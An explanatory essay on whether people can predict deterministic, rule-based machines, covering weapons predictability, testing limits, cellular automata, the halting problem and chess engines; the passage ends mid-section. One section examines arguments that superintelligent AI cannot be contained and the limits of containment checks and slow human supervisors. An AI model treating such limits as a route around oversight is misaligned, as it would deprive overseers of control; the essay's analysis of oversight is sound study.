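# Can People Predict Machines That Follow Fixed Rules?

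## What it means to predict a machine that follows fixed rules

A deterministic system always behaves the same way when it starts in the same state and receives the same inputs. Its state is the full set of values it holds at one moment. A pocket calculator is deterministic, so if it shows 56 for seven times eight today, it will show 56 tomorrow. A lift controller is nearly deterministic. Its state consists of the current floor, the direction of travel, whether the doors are open, and the calls still waiting. If it starts in the same state and receives the same button presses at the same moments, it will send the lift to the same places in the same order.

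A rule-based system makes decisions by following instructions that people wrote, rather than patterns it learned from data. A card-game program that shuffles with a physical source of noise is rule-based but not deterministic. A neural network, whose behaviour depends on numbers tuned over many examples, can be deterministic once its training has stopped, even though nobody wrote its rules. Surprises are hardest to excuse when a machine is both rule-based and deterministic, because people wrote every rule and nothing inside depends on chance. It seems that somebody should be able to say in advance what such a machine will do.

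People can often predict a machine that follows fixed rules, but determinism alone isn't enough. It guarantees only that two runs from the same state with the same inputs will match. To predict the first run, a person needs the rules, the exact starting state, the inputs that will arrive, and enough time to work out the consequences before the machine does. The rules and starting state are available when the code and memory can be inspected, so the difficulty is usually in knowing the inputs and having enough time.

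Physical systems are also hard to predict because nobody can measure their starting state exactly. Suppose a weather model were perfect and deterministic, but the error in today's measurements doubled every day. After ten days the error would be about a thousand times larger (2¹⁰ is 1,024), so instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only ten days. Digital machines avoid part of this problem because an engineer can copy their memory bit for bit without error, but their sensor readings still depend on an outside world that nobody can copy.

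### The process, the next action and the outcome

People who ask whether a machine is predictable may want different things. A lift engineer may know the scheduling rule perfectly, which is knowledge of the process. Someone waiting on the fourth floor wants to know whether the lift will stop there next, which calls for action-level prediction, a forecast of the machine's next action. The building manager may care only that everybody gets upstairs within three minutes, which calls for outcome-level prediction, a forecast of the result without a forecast of each action along the way. The manager can be right about the three minutes without knowing where the lift will stop next. Even the engineer may not know the next stop, because it can depend on buttons that nobody has pressed yet.

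The best-known version of this distinction comes from work on weapons. In June 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross brought together specialists in robotics and artificial intelligence to discuss how far people can control machines that act by themselves. Its report on the meeting, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), separates predictability in a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, from predictability in a broad sense, knowing what will happen when the system is switched on in a particular circumstance.

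Its main example is the anti-personnel landmine. A mine explodes if more than a certain weight presses on it, which is about as simple as a machine's rule can be. In the narrow sense, it is highly predictable, but the soldier who buries it can't say who will step on it or when, or even whether it will be a person. The ICRC links this uncertainty to the indiscriminate harm that mines have done to civilians and to the 1997 treaty that prohibited them.

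The soldier lacks the input. More computing power would not help, since the rule takes a single step. The mine is a clear example but a slightly misleading one, because it is predictable in the narrow sense and other machines with fixed rules may not be. The ICRC says that rule-based algorithms generally give a predictable output for a given input, but that more complex software and more sensors make a system less predictable, "even for deterministic (rule-based) software". It considers machine learning much less predictable. The point about rule-based software is still important, because most existing weapons that select and attack targets by themselves run on simple written rules.

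A second weapon in the same document shows how much predictability depends on the circumstances of use. An anti-radar loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone, searches for a set type of radar signal, then flies at the source and explodes. This rule is also short and known, but the user doesn't know which radar the weapon will attack, where, when, or whether civilians will be nearby. If the user confines the weapon to one airfield and ten minutes, they know much more about what it will hit, even though the software hasn't changed. The ICRC concludes that predictability depends on more than the technical design, and that limits on the task, surroundings, area and duration can all increase it. By the same reasoning, a machine that was predictable in one place may no longer be predictable if someone moves it elsewhere.

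People can also predict an outcome without being able to predict the actions that lead to it. The ICRC compares systems that learn by trial and error to a drop of water that lands on top of an unmapped mountain. Anyone can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, but not which way it will go or when it will arrive. The comparison fits the lift just as well, and it matters for oversight. A supervisor who only needs to know that the drop will reach the lake may not need to know its route, but would need to if there were a village on one side of the mountain.

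Reliability differs from predictability. It is how consistently a system works as intended, and it can be measured by counting failures. A mine that explodes every time the set weight presses on it is perfectly reliable, but that doesn't help anyone predict who the victim will be. An old car that starts on two mornings out of three is unreliable, though its owner can predict quite well what it will do once it starts. Engineers have long measured reliability, and it is easy to mistake a good reliability score for evidence that people can predict what a system will do. Wendell Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, observed that weapons had traditionally been judged by reliability and similar engineering terms, and asked for separate definitions of predictability and risk.

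People have been slow to agree on such definitions. In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from the demands that a machine should do what people expect of it and that it should do so for reasons people can follow. In its press notice for the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR acknowledged "significant ambiguity" about what either demand means.

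*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises fifteen UNIDIR studies, whose findings suggest a useful distinction between technical and operational unpredictability. Technical causes lie inside the machine, such as hidden interactions among its parts that create feedback loops. Operational causes depend on where the machine is working, what other machines it encounters and how well its users understand it, so the same machine can be predictable to its designer but not to its operators. Spazian and colleagues conclude that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable. They also think hidden interactions are more likely in systems that rely on machine learning, so their findings should be applied to rule-based machines with care, although feedback loops can arise without learning.

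### How fast the possibilities multiply

Hidden interactions are hard to find mainly because there are so many combinations to check. Each on/off parameter doubles the number of combinations, so a controller with thirty of them has 2³⁰ possible states, or about 1.07 billion. A test rig that checks 1,000 states a second would finish in a little over 12 days. A careful manufacturer might do this, though it would be tedious.

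Doubling the number of parameters to sixty squares the number of states, to about 1.15 billion billion. At 1,000 a second, the same rig would need about 36 million years to get through them. A rig a thousand times faster could cover only about ten more parameters in the same time, because each parameter doubles the number of states and ten doublings come to about a thousand. Sixty parameters is not many for a real program, since a single whole number in a modern computer's memory commonly takes up 64 on/off values.

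Counting states also leaves out time. A machine's update rate is how many times a second it reads its inputs and computes its next action. Suppose a controller updates 100 times a second and reads one sensor, which can only be on or off. In 0.3 seconds it takes 30 readings, which can form 2³⁰ different sequences, the same 1.07 billion as before. In 0.6 seconds there are 2⁶⁰ possible sequences. Any of these sequences could in principle lead the machine to a state that no other sequence does, if its memory stores enough of the readings.

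The update rate affects the supervisor more directly. If a person needs 1.5 seconds to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and press a button, the controller makes 150 decisions in that time. (The true figure varies a great deal with the person and the task.) Even if a very quick person takes only a fifth of a second, the controller makes 20. The person can therefore only react to past decisions, not approve or refuse the current one. This is one reason why a human who watches and can intervene may have less control than it seems.

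A machine can have many states and still be easy to predict. Sixty light switches, each wired to its own lamp, have 1.15 billion billion states, yet a child can say what any switch will do. Prediction gets hard when parameters interact, so that the effect of one depends on the settings of several others. A large system has too many cases to check one at a time, so a forecaster who wants to cover all of it has to find some structure that makes most of the cases alike.

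### Running a copy, testing a sample, proving a property

There are three basic ways to forecast what a program will do, and each gets around the numbers at a different price.

The most direct way to predict a machine that follows fixed rules is to run a copy of it. If the machine is deterministic and the copy has the same state and receives the same inputs, it will behave the same way, and nobody needs to understand the rules, however complicated they are. The copy does have to run faster than the original to produce a forecast before the event. For some programs, there is no quicker way to get the result than to run them, and it has been proved that no general method can answer every question about every program. For machines out in the world, the greater problem is that their future inputs are unknown. For example, a copy of a landmine's mechanism can show whether a given footstep will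 set it off, but predicting when the mine will explode also requires knowing when someone will step on it.

Engineers deal with this by simulation, running a copy of the machine in an artificial world with inputs they invent. The forecast is then only as good as the artificial world. The ICRC points out that building a faithful simulation requires knowing all the critical scenarios beforehand, and those are what the engineers were hoping to discover. Someone then has to test the simulation for accuracy, and there is no obvious point at which to stop testing.

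The second way is to test a sample of cases and reason from the sample to the rest. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So 3,000 tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 cases. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a billion cases requires about three billion tests without a failure.

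This is a real forecast, and good enough for many purposes, but it covers the machine's overall reliability and can't tell us what the machine will do at a particular moment. It also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. That is hard to achieve for self-driving cars because dangerous situations are rare, and the ICRC estimates that finding enough of them could take millions or billions of kilometres of driving. It adds that testers can't cover every input or even know what percentage of the possible outputs they have covered. The assumption fails entirely when an opponent picks the inputs, because someone trying to fool the machine will look for the one case in a billion that works and present it every time.

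The third way is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property. A property is a statement meant to hold in every run. For example, a crossroads might have two traffic lights and a rule that a light may turn green only while the other is red. The property to prove is that the two are never green together.

Both lights start red, so the property holds at the beginning. If it holds at some later moment and one light then changes, it still holds after the change. A light that turns red cannot create two greens, and the rule allows a light to turn green only when the other is red. The same reasoning applies to every later change. This proof takes a few lines, and it would be no longer if the controller had sixty more settings for rain, rush hour and pedestrians, provided that none of them could override the rule. Because the proof doesn't check cases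 one by one, it can cover in an afternoon what would take 36 million years to test.

This proof doesn't show which light will be green at noon. It also doesn't guarantee that traffic will move, since a controller that kept both lights red forever would satisfy it. And it assumes that the lights change one at a time. If each light has its own processor, and both processors check the other light at the same instant while both lights are red, both lights turn green. Programmers call this fault a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of several simultaneous processes finishes first. The proof is correct for a model in which simultaneous checks can't occur, but it doesn't cover a crossroads built this way.

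To predict a machine that responds to its surroundings, a model has to include those surroundings, and the sky around an aircraft is easier to describe than a street. The ICRC is pessimistic about verification in such cases. It notes that stringent standards exist for simpler systems such as aircraft autopilots, but the methods behind them do not yet extend to self-driving cars.

### From Lovelace to Samuel

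The debate over whether a machine can surprise the people who wrote its rules is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. To prevent exaggerated ideas of what it could do, she wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

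Alan Turing discussed this in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, as one of the objections to the idea that machines might think. One variant of the objection is that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He expected critics to attribute this to him rather than to the machines. His better reply was that the objection falsely assumes that a mind presented with a fact immediately knows all its consequences. If that were true, there would be no point in working anything out, and anyone who had read a program would already know everything it would do.

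Elsewhere in the paper, Turing described a small program he had set up on the computer at Manchester, using only a thousand units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried.

The challenger sees the machine's replies but never its program. Anyone who had the program could have worked out the next reply with pencil and paper and enough patience, so Turing did not show that the machine was unpredictable to its author. He showed how little an outsider may learn by watching a deterministic machine, even a tiny one, and modern encryption relies on much the same fact. In the same paper he remarked that computers are in one way easier to predict than the physical world, because small errors do not grow in an ideal machine with distinct states.

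Ten years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) shifted the argument from whether machines can surprise people to whether people can understand them in time. He entirely rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and that a machine made by people must therefore stay open to human interference at every moment. He granted that people may eventually understand the elements of any machine's behaviour, but denied that they would do so in less time than the machine takes to act, "or even within any given number of years or generations". Human criticism of the machine could then be correct but too late to be useful. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall and understands what is about to happen, but hits it before the brakes can work.

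Much of the article concerns a checkers program that IBM had developed. The program used the record of earlier games to adjust the weights it gave to different features of the board, and Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat the person who had programmed it. It is not purely rule-based, since part of its play comes from experience. But Wiener's argument about time doesn't depend on learning, only on a machine working through its data faster than people can follow. The argument would also apply to a simpler game-playing machine he describes, which evaluates each move in a rigid way.

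The programmer was Arthur Samuel of IBM, who replied in the same journal, *Science*, a few months later, under Wiener's title with the words "A Refutation" added. Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Except when it malfunctions, he said, it puts out only what people have put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer also supplied. Even a program that rewrites its own rules does so only because someone has told it how.

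Samuel and Wiener were talking past each other on the central point, because Samuel's claim is about where a machine's behaviour comes from and Wiener's is about when people can know what that behaviour will be. The controller with sixty parameters fits both claims. Every response it can give follows from code that a person wrote, but for nearly all of its states, nobody has checked what the response is. Tracing a disaster back to a line of code afterwards confirms Samuel's claim and may well settle who is to blame, but it doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the disaster. The popular belief goes wrong in concluding from "we made it" that "we can always step in". The two men did disagree about other things. Wiener was willing to call the checkers program original and Samuel was not, though it is hard to name an observation that would settle the question.

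Wiener also said that a switch that stops the machine is not enough if the operator lacks the information to know when to use it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot stand because he gets no sense of where his limbs are. For an intervention to work, the operator has to notice the problem, understand it and act before the machine does the harm. An operator can be too late even when the machine is slow. Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner may go bankrupt with a vast stock of bottles that nobody will buy because he learned too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

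## Cellular automata and other very small programs

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once according to one fixed rule. A landmine also follows a fixed rule, but it is hard to predict because nobody knows who will step on it. A cellular automaton has no sensors, and anyone can write down its starting row exactly. If people still can't predict what it will do, the difficulty must be in working through the rule.

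In an elementary cellular automaton, the simplest kind, each cell is black (1) or white (0). Its next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, from 111 down to 000, and a rule assigns a next colour to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The eight assigned colours, read as a binary number, give the rule its name. Many of the 256 rules are equivalent, which leaves 88 groups with different behaviour (Gershenson, 2011, *Facing Complexity*).

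### Two rules worked by hand

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Under Rule 30, the next colour is left XOR (centre OR right). In words, if the cell or its right neighbour is black, the cell takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour, and otherwise it copies its left neighbour. Starting from a single black cell, the two rules give these rows:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
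|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 turns 101 into 10001. The middle cell stays white because both its neighbours are black. The cells on either side of it turn white because they have no black neighbours, and the cells at the new ends turn black because they have one each.

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Each black cell sends its colour to both sides, and two contributions that meet cancel out. A cell is therefore black when an odd number of routes lead to it from the starting cell. To reach position *x* after *t* steps, a route must go right *k* = (*t* + *x*)/2 times and left the remaining times, and the number of such routes is the binomial coefficient C(*t*, *k*). The cell's colour is C(*t*, *k*) modulo 2, that is, 1 if the coefficient is odd and 0 if it is even. (If *t* + *x* is odd, no route exists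 and the cell is white.)

The coefficient is odd exactly when every power of two that makes up *k* also appears in *t*, so nobody has to calculate the coefficient itself. One million is the sum of seven powers of two (2¹⁹ + 2¹⁸ + 2¹⁷ + 2¹⁶ + 2¹⁴ + 2⁹ + 2⁶), so row one million contains exactly 2⁷ = 128 black cells among about two million. A patient person could locate all of them with a pencil, while running the rule row by row would take about a trillion cell updates.

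Some forecasts about Rule 30 are just as easy. Its pattern grows by one black cell at each end with every step, so row one million is 2,000,001 cells wide and black at both ends. But nobody knows a formula for the centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.

### The open questions about Rule 30

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who first studied Rule 30 in the early 1980s, offered a total of $30,000 in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) for answers to three questions about its centre column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the *n*th cell always takes work at least proportional to *n*. The direct method takes work proportional to *n*², so finding a cell ten times further down takes a hundred times as much work.

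All three questions still appear to be open. The numerical evidence suggests that the column behaves like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram found no repetition in the first billion steps, and he counted 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones, a difference well within the range expected from a billion fair tosses. But he also gives a warning example, a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for 251 steps and then keeps one value for at least a million more.

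The best-known partial result is Erica Jen's proof from 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. It relies on running Rule 30 sideways, since you can work out a cell's left neighbour from the cell itself, its right neighbour and the cell directly below it. If two adjacent columns repeated, everything to their left would have to repeat too, and the starting row makes that impossible. Because the argument needs two columns, it doesn't settle the prize question, which is about a single column.

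*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, September 2026) proved that no column can settle permanently on a single colour, whatever finite pattern of black cells the automaton starts from. Under Rule 90 a column can, since a white centre with one black cell on each side stays white forever. The paper is a single-author preprint, and it leaves open even the next case, in which a column ends up alternating between two values. Forty years after Jen's proof, nobody can rule out that the column does this after some enormous number of steps.

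Rule 90's test reads the binary digits of *t* and *k* one pair at a time and has to remember only whether it has failed yet, so a machine with two states can run it. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a shortcut of this type for Rule 30's centre column, reading the digits of the step number from lowest to highest, would need at least 8,191 states. This doesn't rule out a larger machine.

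Rule 30 has regularities that an attacker can exploit without a formula for the whole column. Wolfram proposed the rule as a generator of random numbers for encryption, and cryptographers soon broke it. *Insights Gained after a Decade of Cellular Automata-based Cryptography* (2024) traces one of the attacks, by Meier and Staffelbach, to the rule's simple dependence on one of its outer neighbours, the same feature that lets the rule be run sideways.

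### What irreducibility means and how much of it is proved

Wolfram calls a program computationally irreducible if no method finds its result with much less work than running it. The definition allows for small savings, which are nearly always available. For example, a programmer can store the outcome for every short block of cells and then advance several steps at a time. Rule 90 is reducible. Rule 30 is conjectured to be irreducible, and the main evidence is that everyone who has looked for a shortcut has failed.

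More is known about Rule 110, under which a white cell copies its right neighbour and a black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that Rule 110 is universal: with a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting it is P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that computers can solve in reasonable time (a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's size). If many processors working in parallel could predict Rule 110 dramatically faster than one processor can, they could do the same for every problem in that class. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved that it isn't.

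Even without that conjecture, Rule 110 has no shortcut as drastic as Rule 90's that works for every starting row. Rule 110 can simulate other computers without losing too much speed, so such a shortcut would drastically shorten every long computation. A standard theorem about running times shows that some computations can't be shortened that much.

The qualification "every starting row" matters because some rows are easy to predict. An all-white row under Rule 110, for example, stays white. Gershenson writes that the future state of Rule 110 cannot be known without running it, which is too strong as stated. Universality means that some starting rows are hard to predict, but we can't tell from universality alone whether a particular row is one of them.

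Rule 110 can also arise from parts that are dull on their own. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, reproduced it by alternating three simple, symmetrical rules along the row. More than 90 per cent of random starting rows settled into Rule 110's behaviour. An engineer who tested each rule separately would have found nothing to worry about. It seems engineers need to test how components are arranged as well as the components themselves.

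### A five-state machine and its forty-year proof

It can be hard to predict whether a program will ever finish. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a head that moves along a tape of 0s and 1s. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. A machine with five states needs only ten instructions.

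In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked for the most steps a two-symbol Turing machine with *n* states can take on a blank tape before stopping. This maximum is the Busy Beaver value S(*n*). *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870.

An ordinary computer can run that many steps in about a second. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine that takes that many steps in 1989. The hard part was proving that no other five-state machine runs longer and then stops, because a machine still running after a billion steps may stop at the next one or never. Blanchard and colleagues enumerated 181,385,789 machines and determined whether each one halts, using the Coq proof assistant to check the reasoning. Their proof established the first new Busy Beaver value in more than 40 years.

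Because of this result, anyone who sees a five-state machine reach step 47,176,871 from a blank tape knows that it will run forever. If people could compute S(*n*) for every *n*, they could tell whether any given Turing machine will stop by running it for S(*n*) steps. This is impossible, because no program can decide in general which programs stop.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in all cases. The proof starts by assuming that a perfect checker H exists. A second program, D, takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P would stop when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no.

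When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H predicts that it will stop, and it stops if H predicts that it will loop forever. H is wrong in both cases, so a perfect checker can't exist.

Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 to every property of input–output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as answering 7 to every input. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for all programs whether they have a given property of this kind.

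The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. Suppose C decides correctly whether a program answers 7 to every input. Take any program M with its input, and write a new program that first runs M to the end and then answers 7, whatever its own input was. If M halts, the new program always answers 7. If M never halts, the new program never answers at all. C's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether M halts, which no checker can do for every M. The same construction works for any other property of this kind. (If a program that never answers already has the property, use the opposite property instead.)

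### Do the theorems show that AI cannot be contained?

Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian, Antonio Fernández Anta and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They consider a containment program that must decide, before it lets any other program run, whether that program would harm people. One program it might have to check runs an arbitrary machine to the end and then does something harmful, so it causes harm exactly when the machine halts. A perfect test for harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such test exists.

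The proof is sound, but the paper's title overstates it. The proof shows that no test gives the right answer for all programs. A developer can still choose a program they are able to analyse, or write one so that the analysis is easy, and the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about that program. For example, halting is undecidable in general, but the Busy Beaver collaborators settled it for every five-state machine. Engineers also prove facts about particular systems, such as software that keeps aircraft apart.

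A containment program could also answer "don't know" and block any program it can't show to be harmless. It would block some harmless programs, but the theorem only rules out a test that always decides and is never wrong.

This reply has limits. Even some small programs are very hard to analyse. For example, whether a six-state Turing machine nicknamed Antihydra halts depends on an unsolved problem in number theory. If an AI system writes and runs new programs, its supervisor again faces programs that the supervisor didn't choose, and refusing every unproved program might then mean refusing nearly every useful one.

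Gabriel Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a non-trivial standard of behaviour. They propose instead to build models from a finite set of operations already proved acceptable, and to require every model to reach a final state within a finite number of steps. Halting is easy to guarantee, because a counter can stop any program after a million steps. A controller that has to run for years can apply the same kind of limit to each update, so that every decision ends within, say, a hundredth of a second.

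But a program can stop on schedule and still do harm before its last step. Because the counter limits the program to a million steps, working out what it might do is no longer impossible, though it still takes a lot of computation. Safety also depends on the approved operations, and the proof has to cover combinations of them as well as each one alone, since each of Noronha's three rules would have passed an inspection for simplicity.

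A more basic reason why undecidability is not the main obstacle for real machines is that the theorems assume unlimited memory, which no computer has. A computer with fixed memory and no new inputs has only finitely many states, so it must eventually either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. Every question about its future is therefore decidable in principle. For example, an observer who records its states can eventually tell whether it will halt.

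The computation usually takes too long to be practical. Wolfram points out that Rule 30 on a closed ring of *n* cells must start to repeat within 2ⁿ steps. For the rings he plots, the period grows roughly as 2 to the power 0.63*n*, so ten more cells make it about 80 times longer. One kilobyte of memory holds 8,192 on/off values, so the number of possible states has 2,467 digits. Knowing that the problem is decidable therefore doesn't help a supervisor in practice.

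### When the starting state is slightly wrong

So far, everyone has known the starting state exactly. A machine that reads sensors doesn't have this advantage. The logistic map, a formula that ecologists have used as a simple model of animal populations, shows what can happen. It takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and replaces it with *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*). With *r* = 4, here are two runs whose starting values differ by one millionth:

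| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

On average, the error roughly doubles at each step. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, so an error of one millionth grows to about the size of the whole range from 0 to 1 after about 20 steps. A controller that updated by this formula 100 times a second would take 0.2 seconds to reach that point, which is about the reaction time of a very quick person.

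This difficulty is different from irreducibility, because the logistic map at *r* = 4 is reducible. Its value after *n* steps is sin²(2ⁿ × arcsin √*x*₀), where *x*₀ is the starting value, and a calculator can evaluate this directly without computing the steps in between. But the formula also multiplies any error in the starting angle, arcsin √*x*₀, by 2ⁿ. In practice people don't know the starting value exactly, which is enough to spoil an action-level prediction even though they have a shortcut. Lacking a shortcut is also enough, as with Rule 30, where people know the exact start.

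Long-run averages are much easier to predict. For almost every starting value, the logistic map spends about a fifth of its steps below 0.1 and another fifth above 0.9. A forecaster can rely on those proportions without knowing what the number will be at step 20.

A forecast of a digital machine avoids the gradual growth of small errors only if it starts from a perfect copy. If a forecaster copies a Rule 30 row with one cell wrong, the mistake moves one cell to the right at every step, a fact that Condrey uses in his proof. After a thousand steps, the cell a thousand places to the right of the original mistake will be wrong.

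### Coarser questions can have easy answers

A forecaster who gives up on individual cells may still be able to predict blocks of them. In 2004 the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on all 256 elementary rules. They replaced each block of *N* cells with a single coarse cell, which loses detail, and looked for a new rule that would predict the coarse picture. For every possible starting row, running the original rule for *N* steps and then coarsening the result had to give the same picture as coarsening first and running the new rule for one step.

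This can help with Rule 146, whose fine pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and coloured each coarse cell black only if all three cells in the block were black. The coarse picture then follows Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so every solid black region loses one cell from each end at every step. A run of 30 black cells that lines up with the blocks makes ten coarse cells, which vanish after five coarse steps, or 15 steps of the original. A person can predict this without following the speckled pattern that grows around the run.

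Israeli and Goldenfeld found at least one coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, with their mirror images and colour reversals. They didn't know whether they had failed on these because of limited computing power or something deeper. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched blocks of up to seven cells, which would have taken about 10²⁷ years with the original method. They found 56 new matches between elementary rules, all with blocks of five or six cells. They left open how to prove that a search is complete.

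The finding is weaker than it first looks for Rule 110, the only rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld could count as proven irreducible. They reduced it to Rule 0, under which every cell turns white in one step. The reduction works because the sequence 01010 can appear in Rule 110's starting row but never afterwards. This is true in every run, but a forecaster learns almost nothing from it about what the computation is doing. Rule 146 gives a more useful forecast, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible.

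In Physical Review Focus' *Complexity is Elusive*, Wolfram called the work a "nice, small paper" and said the interesting issue was when such large-scale rules emerge. A supervisor would seem to need to know this, and there is still no general answer. The logical point doesn't depend on having one. *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022), a philosophical analysis of the same idea, argues that irreducibility rules out prediction only at the highest standard of precision. People often need much less precision than that. A chess spectator, for example, can name the likely winner of a match without foreseeing a single move.

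### Forecasting the load on a real processor

Cellular automata are very different from the programs people use every day. In *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*, Garland, James and Bradley (2013) measured how well they could forecast the load that real programs put on a computer. Two of the programs were tiny loops that fill a table of numbers, one row by row and the other column by column. The other two were large: gcc, which translates source code into machine instructions, and the speech recogniser sphinx3.

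While each program ran, they recorded how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle and how often it failed to find data in its cache, a small store of fast memory. They held back the last 4,000 measurements of each recording and tried to forecast them from the earlier ones. To make a forecast, they found the past moment that most resembled the present and predicted that what followed it would happen again. This method doesn't require access to the program's code.

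The typical errors, as a percentage of the range that each measurement covered, were:

| Program | Cache misses | Instructions per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Column-by-column loop | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Row-by-row loop | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| gcc | 14.2 | 20.3 |
| sphinx3 | 20.3 | 36.7 |

For comparison, if the values were spread evenly over the range, always guessing the middle would give an error of about 29 per cent. By that rough standard, the forecast of sphinx3's processor load was worthless. The column-by-column loop was the easiest to forecast, even though its cache behaviour is chaotic. In a chaotic system, small differences grow over time, as they do in the logistic map, so distant forecasts fail long before near ones do.

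Garland and colleagues also wanted a way to tell in advance which recordings would be hard to predict. They used permutation entropy, which depends only on the relative order of successive measurements, not their size. It is calculated by ranking every four successive values from smallest to largest and counting how often each possible ordering occurs. If all the orderings are equally common, the score is 1, and past values give little help in predicting later ones. If a few orderings dominate, the score is lower. For cache misses, the two large programs scored above 0.98 and the loops below 0.7. Garland and colleagues suggest that above about 0.97, behaviour is so complex that its determinism no longer helps the forecaster.

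Four programs are too few to establish a threshold. The loops ran on one type of Intel processor and the large programs on a newer one, so the difference in errors may come partly from the machines. The recordings also measure the load on the processor, not what the program computes, so someone who can't forecast gcc's cache misses may still be quite sure that it will translate the code correctly.

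More data might improve the forecasts but would also slow them down. Garland and colleagues point out that a forecast that takes half a second to compute is useless for controlling a processor that runs through millions of cycles a second.

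## Chess engines

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. It is far larger than a cellular automaton, but nearly as isolated from outside influences. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, and during a game the engine's only inputs are the opponent's moves and the time on the clock. For decades programmers wrote the rules of nearly every engine by hand, and by 1997 one such machine could beat the world champion.

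People who write a chess engine that plays better than they do usually can't predict its next move, even though they know every rule in it, but they would still bet on it to win.

### How a hand-written engine chooses a move

If a game is simple enough, a programmer can write rules that give the right move directly. In 1912 Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a machine that used such rules for one ending, king and rook against king. Andrew Lea, a programmer writing for BCS, the British professional institute for computing, points out that nobody knows such rules for the whole of chess, so engines search ahead instead.

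The engine first lists every legal move, then the opponent's legal replies to each, then its own answers to those, and so on down to a set depth. Programmers count depth in half-moves, where a half-move is one player's turn. An evaluation function then scores each position at that depth by adding up features, each multiplied by a weight. In a formula that the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed in 1949, a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Each available move adds 0.1, and a doubled pawn (one standing behind another of the same colour) subtracts 0.5. If White is a knight ahead but has one more doubled pawn than Black and five fewer available moves, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, an advantage of about two pawns.

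The engine then works back up the tree by a procedure called minimax. It assumes that White always picks the highest score and Black the lowest. Here is a small tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each:

| White's move | Score straight after it | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3, +1, +2 | +1 |
| B (takes a knight) | +3 | 0, +5, +4 | 0 |
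| C | +2 | +4, +2, +3 | +2 |

An engine that searched one half-move ahead would play B and take the knight. An engine that searched two half-moves ahead would find that Black can win the piece back immediately, so White gains nothing overall. It would play C instead, which leaves White two pawns ahead even after Black's best reply.

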